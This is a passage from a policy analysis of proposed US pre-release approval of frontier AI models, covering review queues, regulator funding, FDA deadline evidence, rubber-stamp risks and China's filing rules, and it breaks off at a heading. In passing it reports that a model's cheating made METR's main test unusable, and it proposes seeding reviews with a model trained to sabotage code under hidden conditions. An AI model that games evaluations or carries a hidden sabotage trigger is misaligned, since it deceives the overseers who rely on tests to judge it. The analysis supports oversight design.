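| Secure A.I. Development Act (S.5061) | Introduced | At least 21 days | Fines of at least $100,000 a day |
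| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Introduced; unanimous consent failed on September 29 | 45 days | Testing required before release |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on December 3 | Until the regulator approves | No release without approval |

These periods are long for a developer that releases a flagship every ten weeks, though short compared with an FDA review. If the June 26 preview of GPT-5.6 counted as its release, OpenAI would have had to hand over the model by June 5 to give the government 21 days, by May 27 to give it 30, and by May 12 to give it 45. May 12 was only 18 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The 90 days in the draft order would have required handing over GPT-5.6 by March 28, nearly four weeks before GPT-5.5 came out.

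OpenAI may not have had a version of GPT-5.6 worth testing by then, in which case it would have had to submit an early checkpoint or launch later. If the law counted only the public launch on July 9 as the release, each of these dates would be 13 days later, and the 20 or so preview partners could have used the model while the government was still testing it.

None of these bills is likely to pass soon. They all expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help because Warner and Schiff are both Democrats. The bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Trump's order disclaims any authority for the kind of approval Schiff wants to require.

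## Would approval of every model create a queue?

Requiring approval of every model would probably create a queue with the testers the US government has now. A few more teams of reviewers would remove most of it, but the office would need noticeably more staff than the minimum required to review every model. If an office could finish 48 reviews a year and only 40 models arrived, developers could still wait nearly a month on average.

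### Why waits grow before capacity runs out

Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use. A single team that needs 30 days for an average review and receives a new model every 60 days on average has a utilisation of 50%. If models arrived exactly 60 days apart and every review took exactly 30 days, no developer would wait. In practice, two models will sometimes arrive in the same week, or a review will take 50 days because the model behaved unexpectedly. The team can't use last month's idle days to catch up.

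If models arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait for one team is the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the team is busy. With reviews averaging 30 days, the average wait is 30 days if the team is busy 50% of the time, 120 days at 80%, and 270 days at 90%, even though the team still has idle time.

Waits are much shorter when several teams share one queue, because a model waits only when every team is busy. The Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait.

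Suppose 40 models arrive each year and each takes one team 30 days. Forty is an illustrative figure, between the 19 flagships and the 54 named models that the four leading developers released in the first eleven months of 2026. Thirty days is the longest the June executive order lets the government have a model. The workload, a, is 40 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 3.29 teams working all year. Three teams would fall further behind every year. For a larger number of teams, c, the calculation is:

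- T = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), where c! means 1 × 2 × … × c
- Chance that a model has to wait = T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + T)
- Average wait = chance of waiting × 30 days ÷ (c − a)

With four teams, T is about 27.3 and the other terms in the second line add up to 15.6. The chance of waiting is therefore 64%, and the average wait is about 27 days.

| Teams | Utilisation | Models that have to wait | Average wait before review | Average wait plus review |
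|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 64% | 27 days | 57 days |
| 5 | 66% | 31% | 5.5 days | 35.5 days |
| 6 | 55% | 14% | 1.6 days | 31.6 days |

A fifth team would shorten the average wait by about three weeks, and a sixth would shorten it by about another four days. The fifth team would also make the wait much more predictable, which matters to a company planning a launch. With four teams, about one model in 13 would wait more than 90 days for its review to begin, compared with fewer than one in 500 with five teams.

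An office with six teams looks wasteful because its reviewers have no model to review 45% of the time. A budget committee could easily decide to cut two teams, which would bring the queue back.

An office with four teams would also struggle in a busy year. If submissions rose by 10%, from 40 to 44, the average wait would rise from 27 days to 62. At 48 submissions, the average wait would climb towards 530 days, although it would take years to get there. At 49, the backlog would keep growing indefinitely.

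Developers might like dealing with reviewers who already know their models, but giving each developer its own team would make the waits even longer. If each of the four teams handled ten models a year from one company and couldn't help the others, the average wait would be about 138 days.

The formula assumes that models arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are very long. About 5% of reviews would take more than 90 days. Real reviews would probably vary less in length, especially under a legal deadline. If each took exactly 30 days, the average wait with four teams would fall by about half, to 14 days.

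Bunched launches would lengthen the wait, to about 45 days if models always arrived in pairs. Bunching is a realistic worry because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released three flagship models within nine days in November 2026.

The number of submissions would also depend on which releases the law covered. At the 2026 pace, reviewing all named models would mean about 59 submissions a year from these four developers alone. Four review teams would never catch up, and five would be busy 97% of the time. Including new versions and announced updates would bring the total to about 74 and require at least seven teams, unless small changes got shorter reviews. Developers facing a long queue might shorten it by skipping minor versions, but they might also file early to hold a place, which would not reduce the number of reviews.

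### What government testers can handle now

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, so it has averaged perhaps 20 a year. UK AISI has a similar record, with more than 30 advanced models tested, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). An approval office that received 40 submissions a year would have about twice the workload of either body.

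The comparison overstates what both bodies can do, because an evaluation may last only a few days, cover only one or two risks, and need not end in a decision. CAISI also evaluates some models that no American approval office could have held back. NIST lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. CAISI would still have to do this work under an approval law.

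The easiest way to avoid a queue is to do shorter, less thorough reviews. If every review took a week, two teams could handle 40 models a year with an average wait of about a day. If each took 90 days, the period in the 2024 Senate bill S.5616, even ten teams would be busy 99% of the time.

CAISI reportedly had about 30 staff in spring 2026, which might be enough for three or four review teams if everyone worked only on reviews. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it still had no permanent leader, and its allocation was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

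The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period the money covers.

Several proposals would give CAISI more money. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated $84 million for a fully equipped CAISI and also priced a basic version that could run only the core tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged CAISI, called CAISI+, with its own high-security computing. A discussion draft described in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* would let CAISI charge large developers fees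 and pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale.

| Body or proposal | Yearly funding |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million, a third of it from a loan |
| White House request for CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's basic CAISI | $26 million |
| IFP's fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| Obernolte's draft | $100 million, plus fees |
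| UK AISI | £66 million, before the new £120 million |

IFP's cost estimates give a rough idea of what an office that approves every model would need, although none of these plans is for such an office. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. With IFP's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing added, a ten-person review team would cost about $4.5 million a year. Six teams would cost $27 million, as much as the White House requested for all of CAISI's work in fiscal 2027.

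On these assumptions, going from four teams to six would cost about $9 million a year and cut the average wait from 27 days to less than two. That is a very good bargain if a month's delay to a leading model is as costly as opponents of approval say. The queue is also a weaker argument against approval in principle if Congress could prevent most of the wait for very little money.

The cost could be much higher. IFP allows 8% for computing, but UK AISI has warned that cheaper tests can understate how dangerous a model is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Tests may also need major updates sooner than the many years IFP expects, since cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's main test unusable. An office that had to keep rebuilding its tests would need more staff or have to take staff away from reviews.

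More money wouldn't quickly provide experienced reviewers either. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. But the FDA can't fill all its posts even with fee money to spare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. It says the extra time and resources needed would be manageable because the centres already have technical staff, secure facilities and defence contracts. But those staff presumably have other work, so the centres may have little spare capacity.

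### What drug delays cost

Economists have argued about the cost of drug approval for more than fifty years. The best-known estimate comes from Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a study of the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly ineffective, and estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

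Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the productivity of drug research fell in both the United States and Britain, but more steeply in the United States. They attributed part of the difference to American regulation. Their result supports Peltzman's view that the law reduced innovation, but it also implies that simply comparing the years before and after 1962 overstates the law's effect.

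Critics also questioned how Peltzman measured the benefits. He relied on what doctors prescribed and patients bought, but Congress had acted partly because doctors often couldn't tell which drugs worked. If they couldn't, sales of a drug are poor evidence of its value.

Peltzman's estimate is also weak evidence about queues. The 1962 law made companies run more trials, and it ended a rule that let a drug go on sale after 60 days if the FDA didn't object. His figure combines the cost of the extra trials with the cost of waiting for a decision. For AI, hiring more reviewers would reduce only the cost of waiting.

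Beta blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, are the standard example of deaths caused by delayed approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, points out that the FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency didn't approve it for high blood pressure until the second half of the 1970s. The essay says experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

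The delay was real and probably caused some of the deaths attributed to it. But American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA hasn't approved, so patients with high blood pressure could get propranolol once it was approved for other uses in 1968. The time between 1968 and its later approval for high blood pressure is therefore a poor measure of how long these patients went without it.

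In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell, who made the phrase "drug lag" famous, estimated that another beta blocker, practolol, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. It was already in use in Britain but not in the United States. It then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the middle of the decade. The FDA's caution led to deaths by holding back some beta blockers, but it also spared Americans the injuries from practolol. An estimate of the harm from delay is incomplete unless it also counts the injuries that delay prevented.

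There is better evidence that more reviewers mean faster reviews. The FDA used the drug fees that Congress first allowed in 1992 to hire hundreds of people. The median approval time for a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 study by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Berndt and colleagues (2005) found that approval times were already falling before the fees but fell much faster afterwards.

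*Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) found that having more reviewers shortened approval times, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid their salaries. This is encouraging for an AI office, since Congress could fund enough reviewers without making them depend on developers' money.

The new staff and new deadlines came in the same agreement, so these studies can't fully separate their effects. The improvement also took most of a decade. An AI office that started with a backlog and needed eight years to clear it would delay dozens of flagship models.

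### What delay would cost in AI

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because many people across many industries would use the model. Its examples of these uses include reading medical scans, matching patients to clinical trials, reducing administrative waste and finding new drugs.

This exaggerates the loss. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, but someone waiting for a new model can use the previous one, which is usually only two or three months older. The loss is the difference between the two models over the waiting period, which may be very small for translating medical records but large for a task that only the new model can do. A constant 57-day wait would keep the public about two months behind.

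The essay is more convincing on the regulator's incentives. If an approved model helps someone carry out an attack, journalists and congressional committees will want to know who approved it, but nobody will know whom to blame if a delayed model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment. Officials therefore have a reason to keep asking for more tests, and each one makes everyone behind in the queue wait longer.

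A stronger objection is that waiting for approval would slow cyberdefence. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have a similar model. But defenders can fall behind even without an approval law. IFP notes that the agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure still lacked access to Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

Limited early access would answer much of this objection, because defenders who had the model from the first day of the review could fix flaws while it continued. The June executive order, however, makes trusted partners wait until after the government's own period of access. The order also contains no criteria for choosing these partners, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

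Approval could also help foreign and open models. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that American companies would bear the cost of compliance while anyone could still download open models released abroad. The UK AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

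If American closed models came out 57 days later and open models didn't slow down, the delay would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. With six review teams, the delay would average 32 days and use up between a sixth and a quarter of it. That is a substantial loss, but it affects only what customers can get, because the American developer would still have the better model internally.

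If the same figures hold, a government that blocks a model can only delay the spread of its hacking skills, because an open model with similar skills will appear within about half a year. The delay is still useful if software companies use it to repair their products.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that large firms can afford lawyers and delays that start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. How far this is true depends on who the law requires to seek approval. Few small organisations train frontier models, and Obernolte's draft applies its audit requirement only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But if every firm that fine-tuned a model needed approval, the objection would be correct, because a start-up with one product would earn nothing from it while waiting, whereas Google could keep selling its other models.

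Fees could add to the problem. If 40 submissions a year had to cover the $27 million cost of six teams, each applicant would pay about $680,000 per submission. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a university laboratory probably couldn't. Congress could base the fee on revenue or cover it for small applicants.

Castro also warns that approval would become political. The government might delay a company's next model because of an unrelated dispute, like the one Anthropic was already having with the Pentagon. A queue makes this easier to hide, since an official can punish a developer by reviewing other applications first. Reviewing models in the order they arrive, and publishing the dates, would make that harder.

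The events of June 2026 show that the government can do this without an approval law. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before they went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Hiring more testers wouldn't help much if officials decided without them.

Castro and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also compare approval to censorship before publication. This is a legal objection to requiring permission at all, so it would apply to a one-day review as well as a 90-day one.

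### How much of the wait could happen before launch?

Reviewers can start work on a model before the developer finishes it. With four review teams, a developer that applied eight weeks before its planned launch could get through an average queue and review without delaying the launch. Much of the 57 days would overlap with the developer's own testing. Opponents who add the whole review to the release date therefore overstate the likely delay.

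But reviewers would have to repeat at least some tests on the final model, and even a small amount of repeated work could cause long delays at a busy office. If repeated tests added five days to each review, four teams would be 96% busy and the average wait would rise from 27 days to about 194 in the long run. With five teams, the average wait would be about 15 days. So early filing works well only if the office has spare capacity, or if developers stop making large changes once the review begins.

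Limited access during the review would also reduce the harm from delay, as it did for the 20 or so organisations that got GPT-5.6 early. Even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts that cyberdefenders should get powerful tools early. But with more early users, more people could misuse the model or leak access to it before the review is finished. Developers can't limit access to an open model this way, since anyone can copy its weights.

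A queue would be a poor way to pause AI development, though people who think AI is advancing too fast for society to control would welcome a two-month delay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A queue would instead delay releases while developers kept training the next model, and its length would depend on how many reviewers the office had hired. Supporters of a pause would do better to ask for one directly and base its length on the danger.

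## Would approval become a rubber stamp?

A rubber stamp is a review whose outcome hardly depends on what the reviewers find. An AI approval office's reviews could become rubber stamps even if its staff were honest and capable, because there is no agreement on which test results should stop a release. Deadlines might also weaken the reviews. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines seem to have caused more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times, although FDA economists dispute this.

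### What an approval rate can't show

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether review has become a rubber stamp. Suppose an office reviews 40 models in a year, finds serious problems in four and approves 38, or 95%. The review was real if the office refused two of the four and made the developers fix the other two. But the rate would be the same if the office were a rubber stamp that approved all four without fixes and refused two harmless models over missing paperwork.

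Weak candidates may also drop out before they apply, so the approval rate doesn't count them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites figures showing that about 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval, yet the FDA approves about 60% of applications. These figures imply that of every 100 drugs entering trials, companies apply to sell about 17 and the FDA approves about ten. Companies abandon the other 83 or so before applying. Many of those don't work, and a sensible company would drop them even without FDA review. But companies also know what evidence the FDA will want, so some weak drugs aren't worth finishing. An AI developer might likewise drop or fix a weak model before applying, and the office's records would show only easy approvals.

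A high approval rate can also hide shallow testing. Reviewers who run only a few easy tests will rarely find a serious problem. They may intend to act on any they find, but the public gets little more protection than it would from a rubber stamp.

### How a review becomes a formality

Reviewers need a standard before they can refuse a model. Londoño wrote that nobody knew what had made the models in the 2026 US reviews too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which fall into hazard categories that each require certain safeguards. It calls for US agencies to publish a similar scale for AI within six months. Agencies could probably write the scale that quickly, but developing tests that reliably place a model on it would be much harder.

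The White House's August framework may contain a standard, but the public can't read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that only big companies had read it and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Officials could apply a secret standard strictly, but the public couldn't check whether they had.

Reviewers also depend on the developer for much of their evidence. Carpenter and Ezell describe a regulator that knows a laboratory well but sees only some of its tests, and another that approves a model without seeing the modified version. They compare this with banking, where regulators see hundreds of indicators about each bank every quarter and US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. An AI office could be far smaller, because there are thousands of American banks and only a handful of frontier developers.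 But CAISI has about 30 staff and would have to trust much of what developers tell it. When OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6, they probably saved the reviewers time, but they also gave the applicant a chance to explain away awkward results.

Political pressure can make approval easier or harder. Officials might readily approve a favoured company's model but keep asking a disfavoured company for more tests. In both cases the outcome depends on who applied, so even an office that often refuses models may be ignoring its own findings.

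Who pays the reviewers may also matter. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, interviewed people on both sides of the argument about the FDA's industry fees. Michael Carome of Public Citizen said the fees had tilted the agency towards protecting industry. David Kessler, the former FDA commissioner who helped establish them, thought the agency was stronger "on balance" but warned of "subtle biases". Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues found that the source of the money made little difference to the speed of reviews, but that finding can't show whether reviewers paid from fees were more lenient.

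Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or could easily get a job with one. A reviewer who hopes to join OpenAI may not want a reputation for blocking its launches. But finding a flaw that everyone else missed would impress a future employer. Banning reviewers from moving straight to the industry would reduce this conflict of interest but make them harder to recruit.

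The MONITOR Act would use private testers. They have a more direct conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them, because a strict tester could lose clients to a lenient one. The regulator could avoid this by assigning a tester to each model.

### What deadlines did at the FDA

Researchers have studied fixed deadlines more closely than most of these pressures. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why deadlines can distort a decision. Everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the FDA's fee income depended on meeting its deadlines. But the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

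In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before FDA deadlines had more safety problems once they were on sale. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple challenged the robustness of the result in a reply that year. A 2012 paper covers a longer period, so its figures are a better guide.

Carpenter and colleagues first looked at when approvals happened, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate for drugs still under review was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth. When Congress shortened the deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten in 1997, the peak in approvals moved with it, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

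They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest of a group of 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. They adjusted for the year, the disease, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times higher odds of later receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.92 times higher odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

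The paper describes these figures as ratios of probabilities, but they are odds ratios, which look larger than ratios of probabilities when an event is fairly common. If 10% of other drugs received a new boxed warning, about 27% of drugs approved near the deadline would have received one, which is 2.7 times the share. Companies withdrew only 2–3% of new drugs in this period, so the withdrawal figure is probably based on about ten drugs, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

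The researchers suspected that the rush caused problems in the last stage of review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and plan how to manage known risks. If so, some of the drugs deserved approval but went on sale with poor instructions.

Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, so that more of them are still under review as the deadline approaches. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a study of 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, gives some support to both explanations. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events of other products. But fast reviews are not necessarily careless, since products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The researchers suggested that some applications contained clearer evidence of safety, which let the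 FDA decide sooner, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*.

FDA staff, including Nardinelli and Lanthier, found no deadline effect among 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before 2010 (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors*). They couldn't predict a later boxed warning or withdrawal from how close the approval came to the drug's goal date, Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. The staff concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

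The FDA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its staff also know the agency's records well. The bigger weakness is the study's limited power to detect an effect, because only 11 of the drugs had safety withdrawals and 30 received new boxed warnings. Downing and colleagues also counted the FDA's public safety communications, which gave them 71 affected products. The deadline effect is probably real, but nobody knows its size with any confidence.

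### December approvals

Regulators also seem to hurry when no official deadline requires it. Cohen and colleagues examined 3,312 drug approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe and Asia, mostly from 1980 onwards. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in Europe and Asia, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. American approvals were about 45% more common in the last third of a month than in either of the other two. Regulators approved unusually many drugs in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

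The researchers think officials were trying to finish pending work before a break. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so a year-end quota wouldn't explain a surge in December. Companies didn't seem to time their applications for a December decision either, and the December drugs were no more novel than others.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects, with a similar increase for those approved at the end of a month. The December increase was larger in years when more of the approvals fell in that month. In the most tightly controlled American comparison, however, the December result is only weakly significant; the European one is stronger. Doctors and patients can also report an adverse effect that the drug didn't cause. The researchers' estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year is therefore very rough, and they call it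 a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Did user fees make drugs less safe?

If deadlines did serious harm overall, safety problems should have become more common after 1992, when Congress introduced the deadlines along with user fees. Most early studies found no such increase. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) found none in the rate of boxed warnings.

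*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted a combined 26.7 new boxed warnings and withdrawals per 100 drugs approved after the law, about a quarter more than the 21.2 per 100 approved before it.

None of these comparisons settles whether deadlines make reviews worse, because the law that set the deadlines also paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. The added staff could have made most reviews safer even if the deadline made some worse. Withdrawals are also too rare to reveal a modest change.

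### What carries over to AI

A drug review lasts ten months, and the drug researchers treated the last two before the deadline as the final rush. Most of the 2026 US proposals that set a fixed period give the government between 21 and 45 days with a model, so the whole review would be shorter than that rush. AI reviewers would have the same reason as drug reviewers to leave a difficult question unanswered, especially when several developers want to launch in the same week, though this doesn't mean they would make errors at the same rate.

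A drug reviewer who isn't satisfied can refuse the application and ask for another trial while the drug stays off the market. A model reviewer with one week may have no time for another test and no agreed standard for failure. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. If a law had banned models with a time horizon above 100 hours, the treatment of cheating would have decided whether OpenAI could release the model. OpenAI would have had about as much justification for contesting a refusal as critics would have had for contesting an approval.

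The burden of proof then becomes very important. Apollo Research looked at Claude Opus 4.6 and decided it couldn't give a formal assessment in the time available. If the law requires the developer to show that a model is safe enough, an inconclusive review is a good reason to refuse approval. The 2024 Senate bill S.5616 would instead have let the government prohibit a model only after finding risks that the developer hadn't sufficiently reduced, so a reviewer who couldn't reach a conclusion would have had to let the model through.

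Putting the burden on developers isn't enough, because without agreed tests an office could refuse almost anything. The office would need to set the tests and pass marks before it received the final checkpoint, much as the FDA can agree on a trial's design with a company in advance. Reviewers can often repeat a failed AI test in hours, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years.

An AI office would also find it harder to learn whether its rushed decisions were worse. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval, and most frontier models would be off the market by then. At the 2025–26 pace, the four leading American developers would need about 19 years to release 337 flagships, the number of drugs in the 2012 study. Some faults appear much sooner, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o in April 2025. But investigators may never find out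 which model helped someone plan a cyberattack.

An AI office could borrow two remedies that Cohen and colleagues suggest for the December rush. One is to limit monthly approvals, for example to twice the average of the previous 11 months. This would stop officials from clearing a backlog all at once, though some developers would have to wait longer. The other is to recheck decisions made during a busy period before they take effect. If that took a week, it would matter little to a drug company that had already waited ten months, but it would lengthen a 30-day AI review by almost a quarter.

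### The opposite error

Officials can also be too cautious, because people blame them for the harm they allow and rarely for the benefits they delay. This caution usually slows approvals, so counting refusals won't detect it. Mary Olson, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that such caution had lengthened FDA reviews before user fees were introduced. Carpenter and colleagues note that the agency's critics from the 1970s to the 1990s mainly complained about delays to drugs that it eventually approved.

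The best-known attempt to weigh the two errors suggests that the FDA had been too slow. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee laws gained the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000.

The gain is less exact than it looks, because the researchers calculated it from sales rather than by counting patients whose lives the drugs had saved. They estimated the economic value of earlier sales and divided it by $100,000 to $300,000 per year of life, so the result depends on sales being a good measure of a drug's value. For the loss, they deliberately assumed the worst about the withdrawn drugs, namely that faster review caused every withdrawal and that none of those drugs helped anyone. But they left out harm from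 drugs that stayed on sale. The estimate is decent evidence that faster review was worthwhile, but much weaker evidence of how far the benefits exceeded the harm.

Cohen and colleagues describe incentives that push officials toward approval. People judge drug regulators by how many drugs they approve, and a refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients. Officials can feel these pressures and the fear of blame at the same time, and the rules affect which is stronger. An AI law that allows release when a deadline passes would encourage hasty approvals, while one with no deadline would encourage officials to keep asking for tests.

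There is a reasonable case for more caution with AI than with most drugs, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, while a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could harm people who had never used it. But officials could use the same argument to refuse any model. Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining a horrific outcome doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive response. Officials who refuse a model should therefore have to say what they fear, what they found, and what evidence would change their minds.

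### How to recognise a real review

No single sign proves that a review is real, and an authority could fake most of them for a while.

| Sign | Good evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Changed products | The developer fixes a specific fault and reviewers retest the model | The developer had already planned the change |
| Conditions | Limits on access or tools follow from a particular finding | Every model receives the same standard conditions |
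| Refusals and withdrawn applications | They follow serious findings, whoever the developer is | Officials are punishing a company they dislike |
| Requests for more evidence | The answers sometimes change the decision | Officials keep asking in order to avoid deciding |
| Timing | Clear cases finish early and difficult ones get longer | Developers submit only easy cases |
| Published reasons | Approvals and refusals both explain how the findings met or failed the standard | The explanations are too general to check |

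Altman never said what OpenAI changed during the GPT-5.6 talks, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers' findings had any effect. Publishing reasons would have helped a lot, even with the details of hacking techniques removed. Londoño argues that published reasons and a right of appeal also give officials an incentive to be objective.

An authority could test its own reviewers more directly by training a model to have a hidden fault, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions, and submitting it among the ordinary applications. If reviewers miss the fault, they need better tests or more time. If they find it and the authority approves the model anyway, the authority is a rubber stamp. The exercise would use up one of the year's review slots, so a busy authority would be tempted to skip it.

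## What does China's filing system show about approval at high volume?

China shows that a government can review AI services in large numbers before launch. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, accepted filings for 133 generative AI services in September and October 2026, more than two a day (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). But each filing seems to take about two months or longer. The tests also deal mainly with forbidden content, so they are a poor guide to how long an American authority would need to test a model for hacking skills or help with biological weapons.

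### Which services need a filing

The rules, known as the Interim Measures, took effect on August 15, 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that seven national authorities issued them jointly and that they are binding. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) pointed out in *平衡与发展* that the final version explicitly exempts research and internal use that doesn't reach the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and let its staff use it without a filing.

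Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". In practice, this covers nearly every chatbot or image generator open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses. This account comes from Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024.

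The Measures don't plainly tell companies to wait for permission. They refer to an earlier rule on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service started. The Cyberspace Administration (CAC) kept that filing and added a much harder one for generative AI, which companies complete before launch. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. Companies still have to make both filings, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

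Carvao (2026) warned in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that an American safety review could gradually become a licensing regime unless the law clearly limits it. Something similar had already happened in China, where officials turned a registration that companies could complete after launch into a requirement for launching.

### From the province to the national regulator

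The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the second filing step by step:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and gets a form.
2. It tests its own service and writes a safety assessment. It also prepares its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its rules for labelling training data.
3. It sends these to the provincial office with two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters switched on and one with them off.
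4. Provincial officials check the documents and test the service. If it fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
5. The national office reviews the documents and the technology again. If the service passes, the company gets a filing number. If it fails, the company has to start a new filing.

The unfiltered account is a good idea because it lets officials see whether the model itself behaves well or a filter is hiding its bad answers. An American authority would want the same kind of account for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards.

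Some provinces may not follow these steps. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded the documents. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations.

### What the tests measure

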